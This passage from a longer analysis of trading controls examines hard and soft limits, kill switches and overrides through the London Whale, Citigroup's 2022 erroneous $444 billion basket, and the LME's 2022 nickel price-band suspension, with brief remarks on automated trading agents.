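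That person would also have needed to be independent. Until January, the unit's top risk official had reported to Ina Drew, who ran the unit. The unit then got its first chief risk officer, who had little experience of risk management, and the bank also had a new chief risk officer that month. Officers this new were poorly placed to overrule a team that had made money for years. They might have managed it if the rules had required the traders to stop by default, since withholding approval takes less confidence than ordering a halt.

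Regulators could have provided a second check, but the bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received reports that showed the breaches and did not follow them up at the time. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned to examine the unit's risk management in 2010 but never did (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014).

### What a freeze would have cost

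An automatic freeze could have taken several forms, with very different costs. The most drastic would have forced the unit to sell until it was back under its limit. The traders estimated that closing a third of the portfolio would cost over $500 million. A forced sale might have cost the bank more, because other firms would have anticipated its trades and moved their prices against it. If the breach had been a false alarm, the bank would have wasted that money, which is a strong argument against automatic selling in a market with few buyers.

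A ban on all trading would have avoided those costs but created others. Credit derivatives expire, and a team barred from trading can't replace them. The portfolio lost about $50 million in January when Eastman Kodak went bankrupt after some of the team's protection had expired. With no trading allowed, similar gaps in protection could have opened one after another. Freezing the whole unit would also have stopped the bank from investing its deposits, even though the problem was in one portfolio.

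On March 23 Drew ordered the traders to stop trading. By then the portfolio's notional value was close to its peak, and even using the restated first-quarter figures, more than $4.5 billion of the eventual loss was still to come. The halt kept the position from growing, but the bank could not sell it quickly, and competitors knew about it.

An earlier halt would have left it with a much smaller problem. If losses had been proportional to notional value, the portfolio at its size on December 31 would have lost about $2 billion:

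$6.2 billion × ($51 billion ÷ $157 billion) ≈ $2.0 billion

This estimate is crude because notional value doesn't account for positions that offset each other, and the mix of positions changed over the quarter. But exiting a position three times as large usually costs more than three times as much, so the true figure may well be lower. Either way, the saving would have covered the cost of many mistaken stops.

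The least disruptive freeze would have blocked only trades that added risk. FIA's proposal for a kill switch that still lets a firm close out positions follows the same idea. Such a freeze would have been difficult to apply here because the team had positions on both sides of the market and could describe nearly any new trade as balancing an old one. The program that decided whether a trade added risk would also have needed a risk model, and if it had used the flawed VaR model, it would have allowed trades that it should have blocked.

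A cap on the portfolio's total notional value would have been much harder to argue with, because calculating the total requires only addition. Had the bank set the cap at $75 billion, one and a half times the portfolio's size at the start of the year, the traders would have hit it well before the end of March. A notional cap also blocks some trades that reduce risk. For example, a team that has sold $10 billion of protection on one index can hedge by buying $10 billion on a similar one, but this adds $10 billion to its notional total. Under the cap, the traders could still have reduced their risk by closing existing contracts, though sometimes at a higher cost than hedging. To exceed it, they would have had to ask for a higher cap, because a new model could not have lowered the notional total.

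## Citigroup, 2022: overridable and non-overridable blocks on one order

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but mistakenly created orders worth $444 billion. Within minutes the orders triggered both hard and soft limits, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two. The hard limits blocked $248 billion of the orders, and the trader overrode all the soft limits with a single click.

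A person made this mistake, but a trading agent carried out the sales and chose the size and timing of each one itself. Two British regulators, the FCA (2024) and the PRA, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### The wrong field

A client trade that morning had left Citigroup with about $1.075 billion of exposure to world share prices, and the trader wanted to hedge part of it by selling European shares. A tool for working out such sales was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE turned the entry into a basket, a group of orders for different shares.

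The trader could enter either the basket's value in dollars or a number of units of a share index, and typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40:

58 million × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The regulators put the total at $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader checked the order's size before continuing. The field they looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down, and PTE used −1 in place of the missing price, according to the FCA. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, as it should for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

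### What each control did

PTE then compared the basket with its limits. For orders on their way to Citigroup's execution algorithms, the main settings were:

| What PTE measured | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order in one stock | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | | 200 million |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | 30% | None |
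| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None |

A correct $58 million basket would have averaged about $166,000 a stock and should have triggered no warnings about its size. The mistaken basket triggered 711 warnings. PTE showed them all in one pop-up window, 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens.

Of the 711 warnings, 65 came from hard limits and 646 from soft ones. The window had one button to override the soft warnings and another to cancel everything. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. PTE dropped the 58 orders that had breached a hard limit and kept the other 291.

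A final confirmation window then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Both regulators rightly criticised the 711-line list, but this window showed only a short table with the correct total, and it didn't stop the trader either. Perhaps the trader thought they had already checked the size.

The orders then went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven of them because data was missing or markets were closed for a holiday. An execution algorithm began selling the rest on a schedule meant to last all day. During the selling, other controls in CitiSmart suspended most of the orders for reasons such as too many messages or too large a price move.

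| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard limits blocked | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE passed on to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Stayed free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators' figures come from different points on this path. The PRA's summary gives the $196 billion that left PTE, while the FCA's announcement gives the $189 billion that reached the algorithm. The FCA's figure of $255 billion blocked combines the $248 billion that PTE stopped and the $7 billion that CitiSmart rejected.

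At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to look at the client trade. They expected a position of plus $1.075 billion and saw minus $800 million, growing quickly. They found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 830 seconds:

$1.4 billion ÷ 830 seconds ≈ $1.7 million per second

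At that pace it sold the intended $58 million in about 34 seconds. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The loss could easily have been much larger. The algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion because it was set to spread the sales over the whole day, which happened to give the trader time to notice the error.

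### The limit that London did not have

The hard limits stopped more than half of the basket's value, while the soft limits stopped none of it. The trader dismissed all 646 soft warnings in one decision, so they amount to one test of the soft limits rather than 646. It is also hard to know how many mistakes the soft limits had caught on other days, because when a trader reads a warning and corrects the order, there is no accident to investigate. Citigroup probably didn't know either. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate.

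The hard limits let through $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell, because they applied to each stock separately. With a limit of $2 billion on each of 349 stocks, a basket could reach $698 billion without breaching any of them.

In London, Citigroup had no hard limit on the basket's total value. Its New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. That limit would have cancelled the whole basket, but Citigroup did not extend it to London until 11 days after the accident.

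The firm also cut the single-stock limit from $2 billion to $250 million. That change alone would have given little protection, since 291 orders of just under $250 million each add up to about $73 billion. The lower limit might have blocked most of the basket and still let the desk sell hundreds of times more than intended.

The basket triggered a soft limit of $100 million on its total value. But PTE lacked the market data to calculate that total for this check, so the warning, at the bottom of the 711-line list, showed only that the figure could not be found. A safer design would have blocked the basket until someone could establish its value, though a broken data feed would then stop the desk from hedging. With $1.075 billion unhedged, a 1% fall in prices would cost about $10.8 million, less than a quarter of what the accident cost.

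Even New York's $4 billion limit would let through a $580 million basket created by a trader who typed one zero too many. Citigroup could not sensibly have made the $100 million limit hard, because a desk with over $1 billion to hedge may have good reason to exceed it. Somebody has to judge orders that are larger than normal but not impossibly large, and a soft limit helps with those only if people read the warnings.

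Citigroup had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders sent straight to an exchange, not to those sent through its algorithms. The FCA found that applying the same limit to the algorithms would have cancelled every order in the basket.

### Why people click through warnings

Traders at Citigroup were used to the pop-up. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed it while sending a hedge, but that time there was a real fault, because a software update had wrongly attached price limits to the desk's own orders. The loss was minor. The trader explained that traders often received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

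Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they become more frequent. It is partly a reasonable response to the odds. If one basket in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and a soft limit catches it but also flags 5% of the good ones, the desk will see about 500 false warnings for each true one. A trader who overrides them all without reading will be right 500 times out of 501, while one who spends a minute on each will take over eight hours to find one mistake. The firm might gladly pay for those eight hours to avoid a $48 million loss, but the trader has to get the order out.

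If the limit gave a warning on only 0.1% of good baskets, there would be about ten false warnings for each true one, and a trader would have much more reason to read them. To lower the rate that far, the firm would have to either loosen the limit and miss smaller mistakes, or base the limit on a better measure.

Much of the research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a doctor may know that a patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

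People seem more likely to ignore warnings when they get many at once. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, found that doctors' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to be sicker, so the doctors may just have been busier. But the researchers found no sign that doctors became less responsive to a new alert over time, which suggests that firms can reduce alert fatigue by cutting the number of warnings.

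Mixing serious warnings with trivial ones is another likely cause. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug information. The first sorted its alerts by severity and did not let doctors override the most severe. The second displayed all alerts in the same way, and its doctors accepted only 34% of the most severe ones. Doctors accepted 29% of moderate alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Like the second hospital's alerts, PTE's hard and soft warnings appeared together, in one list.

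Hard limits have caused harm in hospitals too. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors who met the stop did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

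The comparison with trading is imperfect because drug interactions, unlike a $444 billion basket, are often a matter of medical judgement. Citigroup could have replaced the warning's 711 lines with a single line showing the basket's total. ESMA recommends making traders retype an order's details before they dismiss a warning, but this trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong field again. Requiring the total value in dollars would have helped more, because $58 million would not have matched $196 billion.

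Autonomous agents increase the number of warnings. If an agent sends 1,000 orders a second and one in 1,000 triggers a soft limit, its operator will get 3,600 warnings an hour. Nobody can assess that many one at a time, so the agent's designers have to combine them into a few totals or turn the important ones into blocks.

### Alerts that reached the wrong people

Citigroup had two teams that could have noticed the mistake before the trader did. One watched orders from the firm's own desks, but its staff were on leave, and at 08:48 monitoring passed to a colleague who normally watched clients' orders. Eight minutes later, 284 alerts appeared on the colleague's screen within about six seconds, each for an order above $25 million and all traceable to the same trader. The alerts did not block the orders, and the colleague did not escalate them. The covering desk called around the firm and checked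 newswires to find out why the market was falling.

The other team looked for signs of disorderly markets across the firm. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, which covered nearly all of the value at stake. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

Filtering is a sensible way to deal with too many alerts, as long as it keeps the high-value ones. Citigroup had already concluded from the May 2018 accident that it should rank its alerts by value. Better monitoring could have reduced the 2022 loss but not prevented it. Even if someone had understood the alerts at once and cancelled the basket within two minutes, the algorithm would still have sold about $200 million of shares.

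### Limits that had changed earlier

One of the CitiSmart controls suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On May 2 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that with a 5% threshold, the control would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Four days after the accident, Citigroup returned the threshold to 5%.

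Traders in another part of the firm used a system called CitiQuote to send clients automated price quotes for derivatives. They needed a committee's approval to change its maximum size limit, but they did not know this and made about 985 changes without approval between January 2020 and February 2021. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit.

Given those figures, a better rule may be to require committee approval only for increases. A committee that has to approve 70 changes a month will probably start approving them without scrutiny, much as the trader clicked through the pop-up. With only about two increases a month to review, it can ask proper questions about each.

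Citigroup also lost some controls without anyone deciding to loosen them. In January 2021, staff asked engineers to switch off checks in the order router that CitiSmart already performed. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's duplicate-order protection, volume checks and price checks. That May, the router sent orders for one stock at about 600 a second and had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no alerts because the alerts came from the control that was off. The firm had tested its systems only one at a time, and sending test orders through the whole chain might have exposed the gap.

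### The European rules on blocked orders

The main European rules on trading firms' controls are in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. Exchanges run their own volatility controls, such as the price bands that the London Metal Exchange switched off during a surge in nickel prices in March 2022.

Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit its positions, its orders, and the number of instruments and markets it trades. Once the algorithm is running, the firm must check every order against a price range, a maximum value and a maximum volume, and cap the number of messages. The regulation gives no figures for these limits and does not mention baskets. Citigroup had a maximum order value of $2 billion a stock, but the regulators found it too high to be effective.

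For its kill switch to work, a firm must be able to tell which trader, client or algorithm is responsible for each order. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. On May 2 the alerts came quickly enough, but the regulation is much vaguer about how soon people must act on them.

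A firm may send a blocked order if risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This exception is temporary and covers only a specific trade in exceptional circumstances.

Suppose a desk has a hard limit of $4 billion on each basket and a client intends to sell $5 billion. A risk manager could confirm the amount with the client, and the designated person could then release that one basket. The limit would stay at $4 billion for the next order. Raising the limit to $6 billion for the afternoon would be quicker for the trader, but it would also let through any mistaken basket below $6 billion.

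This procedure would not have protected Citigroup on May 2, because none of the orders it sent had breached a hard limit, and the trader could dismiss soft warnings without anyone's permission. The procedure also suits human traders better than agents. A risk manager can verify one large basket, but not each of the thousands of small orders that an agent might send in a minute. For an agent, the firm would have to approve a whole parent order or change the limit itself. A changed limit would need an expiry date and a new maximum to resemble permission for a specific trade.

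ESMA's guidance is that traders should not override a hard block, even with a third party's consent, without a thorough prior review of the limit's settings. Risk management and compliance staff should take part in any change to those settings. This fits slightly awkwardly with the regulation, which allows a firm to release a single order without changing the limit. The most natural reading is that a colleague's quick approval is not enough, and that the firm needs a written procedure which gives the decision to someone outside the trading desk.

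### The position in 2026

The regulation was still in force in the UK in June 2026. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that all ten firms it examined had adequate pre-trade controls, although some compliance staff did not understand them well. The finding is only mildly reassuring, because the firms were not banks like Citigroup and the FCA relied heavily on their self-assessments. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator used attestations, or formal commitments, with two of the firms. In March 2026 the FCA again told firms to make sure their trading controls were robust, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA regulatory priorities reports for wholesale markets and wholesale buy side* (2026).

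In 2024, ESMA and EU national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls as a follow-up to the 2022 Nordic flash crash, in which Citigroup's algorithm had sold some of the shares. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust. The review led to ESMA's guidance of February 2026, which treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. The guidance is not binding, though the underlying regulation is (ESMA, 2026).

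Several of its recommendations would have helped in London. Soft warnings should go to monitoring staff as well as the trader, and a burst of them should prompt those staff to look for unusual trading. Firms should also count how often each limit takes effect and use those counts when reviewing its setting. A count of overrides would be at least as useful, especially if the firm also checked a sample to see how many were mistakes. If traders override a warning 99% of the time and are nearly always right, the firm can loosen or remove it before traders start ignoring other warnings.

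## London Metal Exchange, 2022: price bands switched off during the nickel surge

At 4.49am on March 8, 2022, London Metal Exchange (LME) staff in Hong Kong switched off the only automatic limits on how fast the price of nickel could move. Nickel was trading at $60,000 a tonne, and 79 minutes later it reached $101,365. The limits had covered every order on the electronic market, whether a person or a program had sent it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconstructed the events in a notice of March 2025, when it fined the exchange £9.2 million, its first penalty against a British exchange.

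London Metal Exchange staff switched off the price bands because the nickel orders were intentional, unlike the orders that limits should have caught at Knight and Citigroup.

### How the bands worked

The London Metal Exchange (LME) runs the world's largest market in metal futures. In its main nickel contract, a buyer and a seller agree today on a price for nickel delivered in three months.

Since January 2018, European rules have required electronic exchanges to have automatic ways of halting or constraining trading when a price moves sharply in a short time. Such moves can result from typing errors, faulty algorithms or feedback loops, in which a rising price forces some traders to buy and their buying raises the price again. An exchange can pause all trading or let it continue within price bands.

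The LME had two price bands. The dynamic band was narrow and followed the latest trades. The static band was five times as wide, and its centre stayed fixed for about an hour at a time. On the widest standard settings for nickel, the dynamic band extended $470 either side of its centre and the static band $2,350.

The dynamic band catches isolated mistakes. Suppose nickel is at $30,000 and both bands have just reset. If a trader types $33,000 instead of $30,300, the order is rejected because the dynamic band ends at $30,470. A run of genuine trades can still push the price higher, because the dynamic band moves with each trade. If someone buys at $30,470, the next buyer can pay $30,940. After five such steps the price is $32,350, and the static band slows the run by holding the price there until the next reset.

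The static band limited how fast the price could rise but not the total rise. At $2,350 an hour, it could still go up by $42,300 between the 1am opening and the 7pm close.

### The squeeze

Nickel producers often sell futures to protect themselves against a fall in the price. This gives them a short position, so when the price rises they must cover the loss with cash payments called margin. A producer that is short 10,000 contracts of six tonnes each must pay another $60 million for every $1,000 rise in the price per tonne. It may earn this back later by selling its metal for more, but the margin is due almost at once. Some producers also made a lower-grade nickel whose price had not kept up, so part of their loss was permanent.

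A producer that can't make its margin payments has to buy futures to close its position, or its broker buys them to protect itself. In a short squeeze, many do this at once, which pushes the price up further and makes the next margin payments larger.

Russia, a large nickel producer, invaded Ukraine on February 24, and the price began to climb as traders worried about sanctions. On March 7 it rose 69%. The largest daily gain in the previous two decades had been 14%, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman's *Independent Review of Events in the Nickel Market in March 2022* (2023), which the LME commissioned. Between March 4 and March 7, the exchange's members paid nearly $16 billion in margin.

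Only two of the ten largest short positions were entirely on the exchange, so the LME could not see the others in full. The other holders had made some or all of their trades over the counter, meaning privately with banks and brokers, and one holder had spread its position across twelve firms. The LME had considered collecting reports on these private positions in 2021 but dropped the idea after market participants objected.

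Position limits did not help either because, like Merrill Lynch's order limits, they were too high to affect anyone. Four holders were each short 13,000 to 24,000 contracts, while the regulatory limit for the three-month contract was 80,200.

### March 7 and 8

The nickel market opened at 1am London time, when it was morning in Hong Kong. A team there, usually two people, monitored trading until London staff took over at about 7.30am.

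| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 7, 1.00am | $29,770 | Trading opens |
| From about 1.47am | About $33,000 | Hong Kong staff widen the static band in steps from $2,350 to $6,000 |
| Daytime | Up to about $55,000 | London staff suspend and restore the bands several times |
| 7.00pm | $50,300 | Trading closes |
| March 8, 1.00am | About $50,000 | Trading reopens |
| 3.38am | About $54,000 | Hong Kong staff report that they have widened the dynamic band from $470 to $540 |
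| 4.49am | $60,000 | Hong Kong staff suspend both bands |
| 5.44am | $70,000 | The LME's chief executive, who woke at about 5.30am, is watching the price |
| 6.08am | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 6.33am | $80,010 | The price has fallen back |
| 8.15am | About $80,000 | The LME stops all nickel trading |

March 7 was the first time the static band had constrained trading in any metal. The staff responded by more than doubling its width. By the next morning the wider band was also causing orders to be rejected, and traders were phoning and e-mailing to complain.

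Once the bands were off, prices moved in larger steps. At 6.04am, two consecutive trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300, almost ten times what the dynamic band had allowed.

### Why the staff switched them off

Given what they knew, the Hong Kong staff acted reasonably. They had been trained to look for typing errors, faulty algorithms and technical breakdowns, but not to treat an extreme price move as a danger in itself. They thought their main job was to let people trade at the market price. If a trader confirmed that a rejected order was intentional, the rejection looked like a false alarm.

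This view of the bands was common. In October 2024, the Court of Appeal still described them, in *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor*, as allowing any trade that the parties confirmed was genuine, which would make them soft limits. Home (2025), in *LME fined for failing to hit the brakes in nickel crisis*, linked the staff's decision to the exchange's long free-market tradition.

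Checking whether an order is genuine makes sense for the dynamic band, which mainly catches errors, but not for the static band, which protects against a squeeze. Almost every order in a squeeze is genuine, and a producer desperate to get out at $70,000 will confirm that it means to pay that price. But the LME's software did not let staff suspend the dynamic band alone, so they had to suspend the static band as well to stop the stream of rejections.

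The staff had looked for alternatives to suspending the price bands. On March 7, after a sharp rise automatically halted nickel trading on the Shanghai Futures Exchange, they asked colleagues in London whether the LME would consider a similar pause. One replied that the LME didn't use such pauses. The staff also asked whether they could suspend the bands, but said they were hesitant because they might not be able to tell a crazy price from an error. Their London colleagues told them it would be fine. In their 3.38am e-mail the next day, the staff suggested adding a "widest" setting to the dynamic band so that they could avoid suspending it, but the managers they sent it to were not checking their e-mail overnight.

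Nobody had told the staff in Hong Kong how worried the exchange's leaders were. On the afternoon of March 7, a committee with the power to intervene had considered capping the nickel price but decided against it, partly because a cap might block a justified rise and partly because its members expected the price to fall. Executives then assured the FCA and a worried member firm that they would watch the market and could stop trading if necessary, but they did not arrange for anyone senior to watch it overnight. In the handover message to Hong Kong, London staff mentioned that they had suspended the bands repeatedly and warned that the same could happen again.

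The Hong Kong staff e-mailed about the rising price at 1.22am, 2.54am and 4.42am, and at 5.04am they reported that they had suspended the bands. They could have telephoned a manager instead, but the guidance on when to do so was vague, and in practice staff called only about technical faults.

Junior staff at the LME could suspend the price bands without asking permission, but only senior executives could halt trading. It would have been safer to let junior staff pause the market for a few minutes and require them to get permission to suspend the bands, because a halt is usually easier to reverse than a loosened limit.

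Requiring permission to switch off the bands might not have changed much, because operations managers in London had approved suspensions the day before and could easily have done so again. To make a difference, the request would have had to reach someone who knew about the margin payments. At 6.55am, one executive proposed stopping the market if, at 7.30am, the price was still at least 20% above the previous day's close. At 4.42am, seven minutes before staff switched off the bands, the price had already been almost 25% above that close.

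### How suspension became routine

LME staff had been suspending price bands in volatile markets for several years. An internal incident report from October 2021 described suspensions in tin and copper since March of that year as an "interim measure", because staff could not always adjust the bands by hand quickly enough. The report correctly warned that the market had no protection against errors while the bands were off, but it did not mention the danger of a squeeze.

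The exchange planned some improvements as part of a new trading platform but had no firm date for them, so the interim measure continued. Its written policies didn't mention suspending the bands, so staff had no rules about when they could do it, who had to agree or how long a suspension could last. No earlier suspension had ended in anything like the nickel surge, which probably made the practice look safe.

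In January 2021, outside consultants told the LME that its bands would do little to constrain prices in a volatile market. They did not know about the static band, which the exchange's documents barely mentioned. The LME replied that the static band did what the consultants wanted, but did not mention that staff sometimes switched it off. Later that year, one team at the exchange was considering whether to tighten the static band while another was suspending it.

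Like the reviewers at Knight and Merrill Lynch, the reviewers of the LME's price bands examined how the control was designed to work. They would have learned more from a list of every time the bands were suspended, for how long and why. But the LME kept no reliable record of changes to the bands and had to reconstruct the settings for March 7 and 8 afterwards.

Without such a record, senior managers did not know during the crisis that the bands were off. They found out on about March 9, after they had stopped the market and cancelled the day's trades. The FCA asked about the static band on April 6, but the LME did not disclose the suspension until May 19. The FCA does not allege that the LME meant to mislead it, and attributes the confusion to how few people understood the bands.

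### Could the bands have prevented the surge?

The LME accepts that the price rose faster than it would have if its controls had worked better. It also points out, correctly, that the FCA did not find that the bands could have prevented the disorder. But Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) notes that the FCA did not need to decide whether working bands would have been enough.

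Some arithmetic supports the exchange. With the static band at $6,000, the $41,365 rise that followed the suspension would have taken nearly seven hours instead of 79 minutes. But the LME did not stop trading until 8.15am, almost three and a half hours after the suspension, and by then the band would have allowed a price of roughly:

$60,000 + 3.43 hours × $6,000 ≈ $80,600

At the width set on March 7, the bands would have prevented the spike to $101,365. But they could still have let nickel reach about the price at which trading stopped at 8.15am, leaving the exchange with much the same problem. With the original $2,350 setting, the highest possible price would have been about $68,000. The widening attracted less attention than the suspension, but it had already removed much of the protection.

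These figures assume that the price would have risen as fast as the band allowed, which is far from certain. Oliver Wyman found that traders closed short positions of only about 1,400 contracts on the morning of March 8, or 8,400 tonnes, roughly one day of world consumption. That buying was enough to double the price because hardly anyone was willing to sell. When the two main buyers stopped at $100,000, the price fell by about a fifth within minutes. With more time, new sellers might have appeared, or the buyers might have arranged loans and stopped buying earlier.

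By the morning of March 8, the nickel price mostly reflected how desperate a few buyers were. Russia produces both nickel and aluminium, yet aluminium fell by about 3% on March 7 while nickel rose by two thirds. This weakens the argument that the exchange should have let the market find the right price.

Of the market participants Oliver Wyman interviewed, a few thought stronger controls would have prevented the crisis, many thought they would have slowed it, and some thought the price would have reached the same level later. Most preferred a slower rise in any case. Oliver Wyman itself thought longer halts would have helped most, but the LME had no automatic halts.

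The bands also could not address the main cause of the price rise, which the FCA and the LME agree was the large private positions. Bands do not help short holders meet margin calls, and a band that rejects a high bid stops a short holder from closing the position. The agent stuck with a falling share in the earlier example had the same difficulty, but here each short holder who got out made things worse for the others.

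### Cancelling the day's trades

After stopping the market, the LME had to decide what to do about the trades already made. Its clearing house stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees that both get paid. At the morning's prices, it would have had to collect $19.75 billion in margin by 9am. According to the Court of Appeal, the exchange expected at least five members to default and thought at least four more might.

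If a member had defaulted, the clearing house would have taken on its short positions and had to buy nickel to close them once trading resumed. That would have raised the price and could have caused further defaults. The clearing house's chief executive, Adrian Farnham, told the court that this could be described as a "death spiral".

At 9am, about 25 executives met for 52 minutes and discussed four options.

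| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on the morning's prices | Several members would probably default |
| Keep the trades but base margin on the previous day's closing price | The clearing house might not hold enough money to cover its risks, and members could still default |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | Buyers and sellers would be bound by terms they had not agreed to |
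| Cancel the trades | Traders who had sold at high prices would lose their profits |

The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, decided to cancel all nickel trades made since midnight because nobody at the meeting could identify when trading had become disorderly. The cancelled trades had a notional value of $13.4 billion and included some made at around $50,000 while the price bands were still on.

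The hedge fund Elliott Associates put its lost profit at $456 million. The trading firm Jane Street estimated its loss at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Traders who had bought at up to $101,365 to close short positions no longer had to pay those prices, but their short positions were open again.

Elliott and Jane Street sued the LME. Elliott argued that the exchange had no power to cancel the trades, had given it no chance to object and had acted irrationally, partly because Chamberlain did not know that the exchange's staff had suspended the bands. The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Jane Street did not appeal, and Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024.

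Elliott's claim was difficult partly because the law requires an exchange to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that the court recognised Elliott's trades as property but found that they had always been subject to this power. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal on January 29, 2025. Three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, ending the litigation, according to LME's *Judicial review*.

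The courts decided that the cancellation was lawful, but it may still have been bad for the market. In the executives' defence, they had only a few hours to decide and believed that letting the trades stand would cause a chain of defaults. But a squeeze ends when enough people are willing to sell, and people have less reason to sell if the exchange may cancel their trades. Even when the price was above $100,000, financial firms had sold only about 100 contracts to take profits.

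Cancellation can also turn a balanced position into a risky one. Suppose a trading agent locks in a profit of $2,000 a tonne by selling nickel on the LME at $80,000 and buying the same amount on another exchange at $78,000. If the LME cancels the sale four hours later, the agent is left holding nickel it bought at $78,000, with no sale to offset it. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018, when it completed only half of a paired trade. The agent's designers could program it to respect a published price limit, but hardly to predict a decision like Chamberlain's.

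### Controls since 2022

When nickel trading resumed on March 16, 2022, the LME had introduced a daily price limit, which, unlike the static band, caps the total move over a whole day. The LME (2023) later made these limits permanent for its main metals. Nickel and tin can move by up to 15% from the previous day's closing price, and aluminium and copper by up to 12%. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *LME to lower daily price limits for lead and zinc contracts*, the exchange planned to reduce the limits for lead and zinc from 15% to 12% in June 2026.

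Nickel closed at $28,919 on March 4, 2022. A 15% daily limit would have capped the price at about $33,300 on March 7 and $38,200 on March 8. Even if the price had risen by the full limit every day, it would have taken nine trading days to pass $101,000.

It would now trigger another control before then. Since June 2024, the LME has had a procedure that suspends trading in a metal, without an executive having to order it, if the daily limit affects the metal's closing price in the same direction for three business days in a row. In the nickel example, this would happen at about $44,000. The suspension applies to everyone trading the metal, as proposed market-wide kill switches for AI trading would.

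Daily limits can also block trading when a price move is justified. Suppose the limit is 15% and an embargo makes nickel worth 25% more overnight. Nobody will want to sell at a price only 15% higher, so a steelmaker that needs to buy futures may have to wait until the next day. The LME's working paper on daily price limits acknowledges this trade-off between restricting justified price moves and letting distorted ones through.

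The exchange now also has a "Widest" setting for the dynamic band, much like the one the Hong Kong staff suggested, and has changed its rules on suspending the bands. LME's *Price Bands and other Volatility Control Mechanisms* allows the exchange to suspend the dynamic bands and daily limits only for technical difficulties, and the static bands only in exceptional circumstances. The LME must tell the market if it changes a daily limit.

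The same policy still gives the exchange a general power to operate the bands differently when it thinks this is in the market's interests. The limits therefore bind traders but not the LME. Some discretion is sensible, since a fault in the bands could otherwise block legitimate trading all day. But the policy does not specify who may use this power, which was also unclear in 2022.

Other changes deal with the positions that caused the squeeze. The LME now collects weekly reports on large private positions, which could have revealed the danger before March 2022. The exchange also took over responsibility for setting its position limits from the FCA on July 6, 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *LME Publishes Update On Its Approach To Position Management*. A limit below 24,000 contracts would have constrained at least the largest short position of 2022 while its holder could still reduce it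 without causing a panic.

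## Compound and Hyperliquid: trading code with no override, and with one

The London Metal Exchange could suspend its price bands and cancel a morning's trades because it controlled its own software. Some blockchain projects deliberately give up that control. In September 2021 a faulty update to Compound, a lending service, began giving away tokens worth tens of millions of dollars, and nobody could stop the payments for nine days. Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange, had the opposite problem in March 2025, when the people who run its blockchain overrode the market within minutes and chose a settlement price that saved the exchange's own trading pool about $11 million.

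Hyperliquid's pool is a trading agent. Compound's code makes loans and payments instead of trades, but both cases raise the question of who may step in when an automated system goes wrong.

### Why Compound had a week's delay

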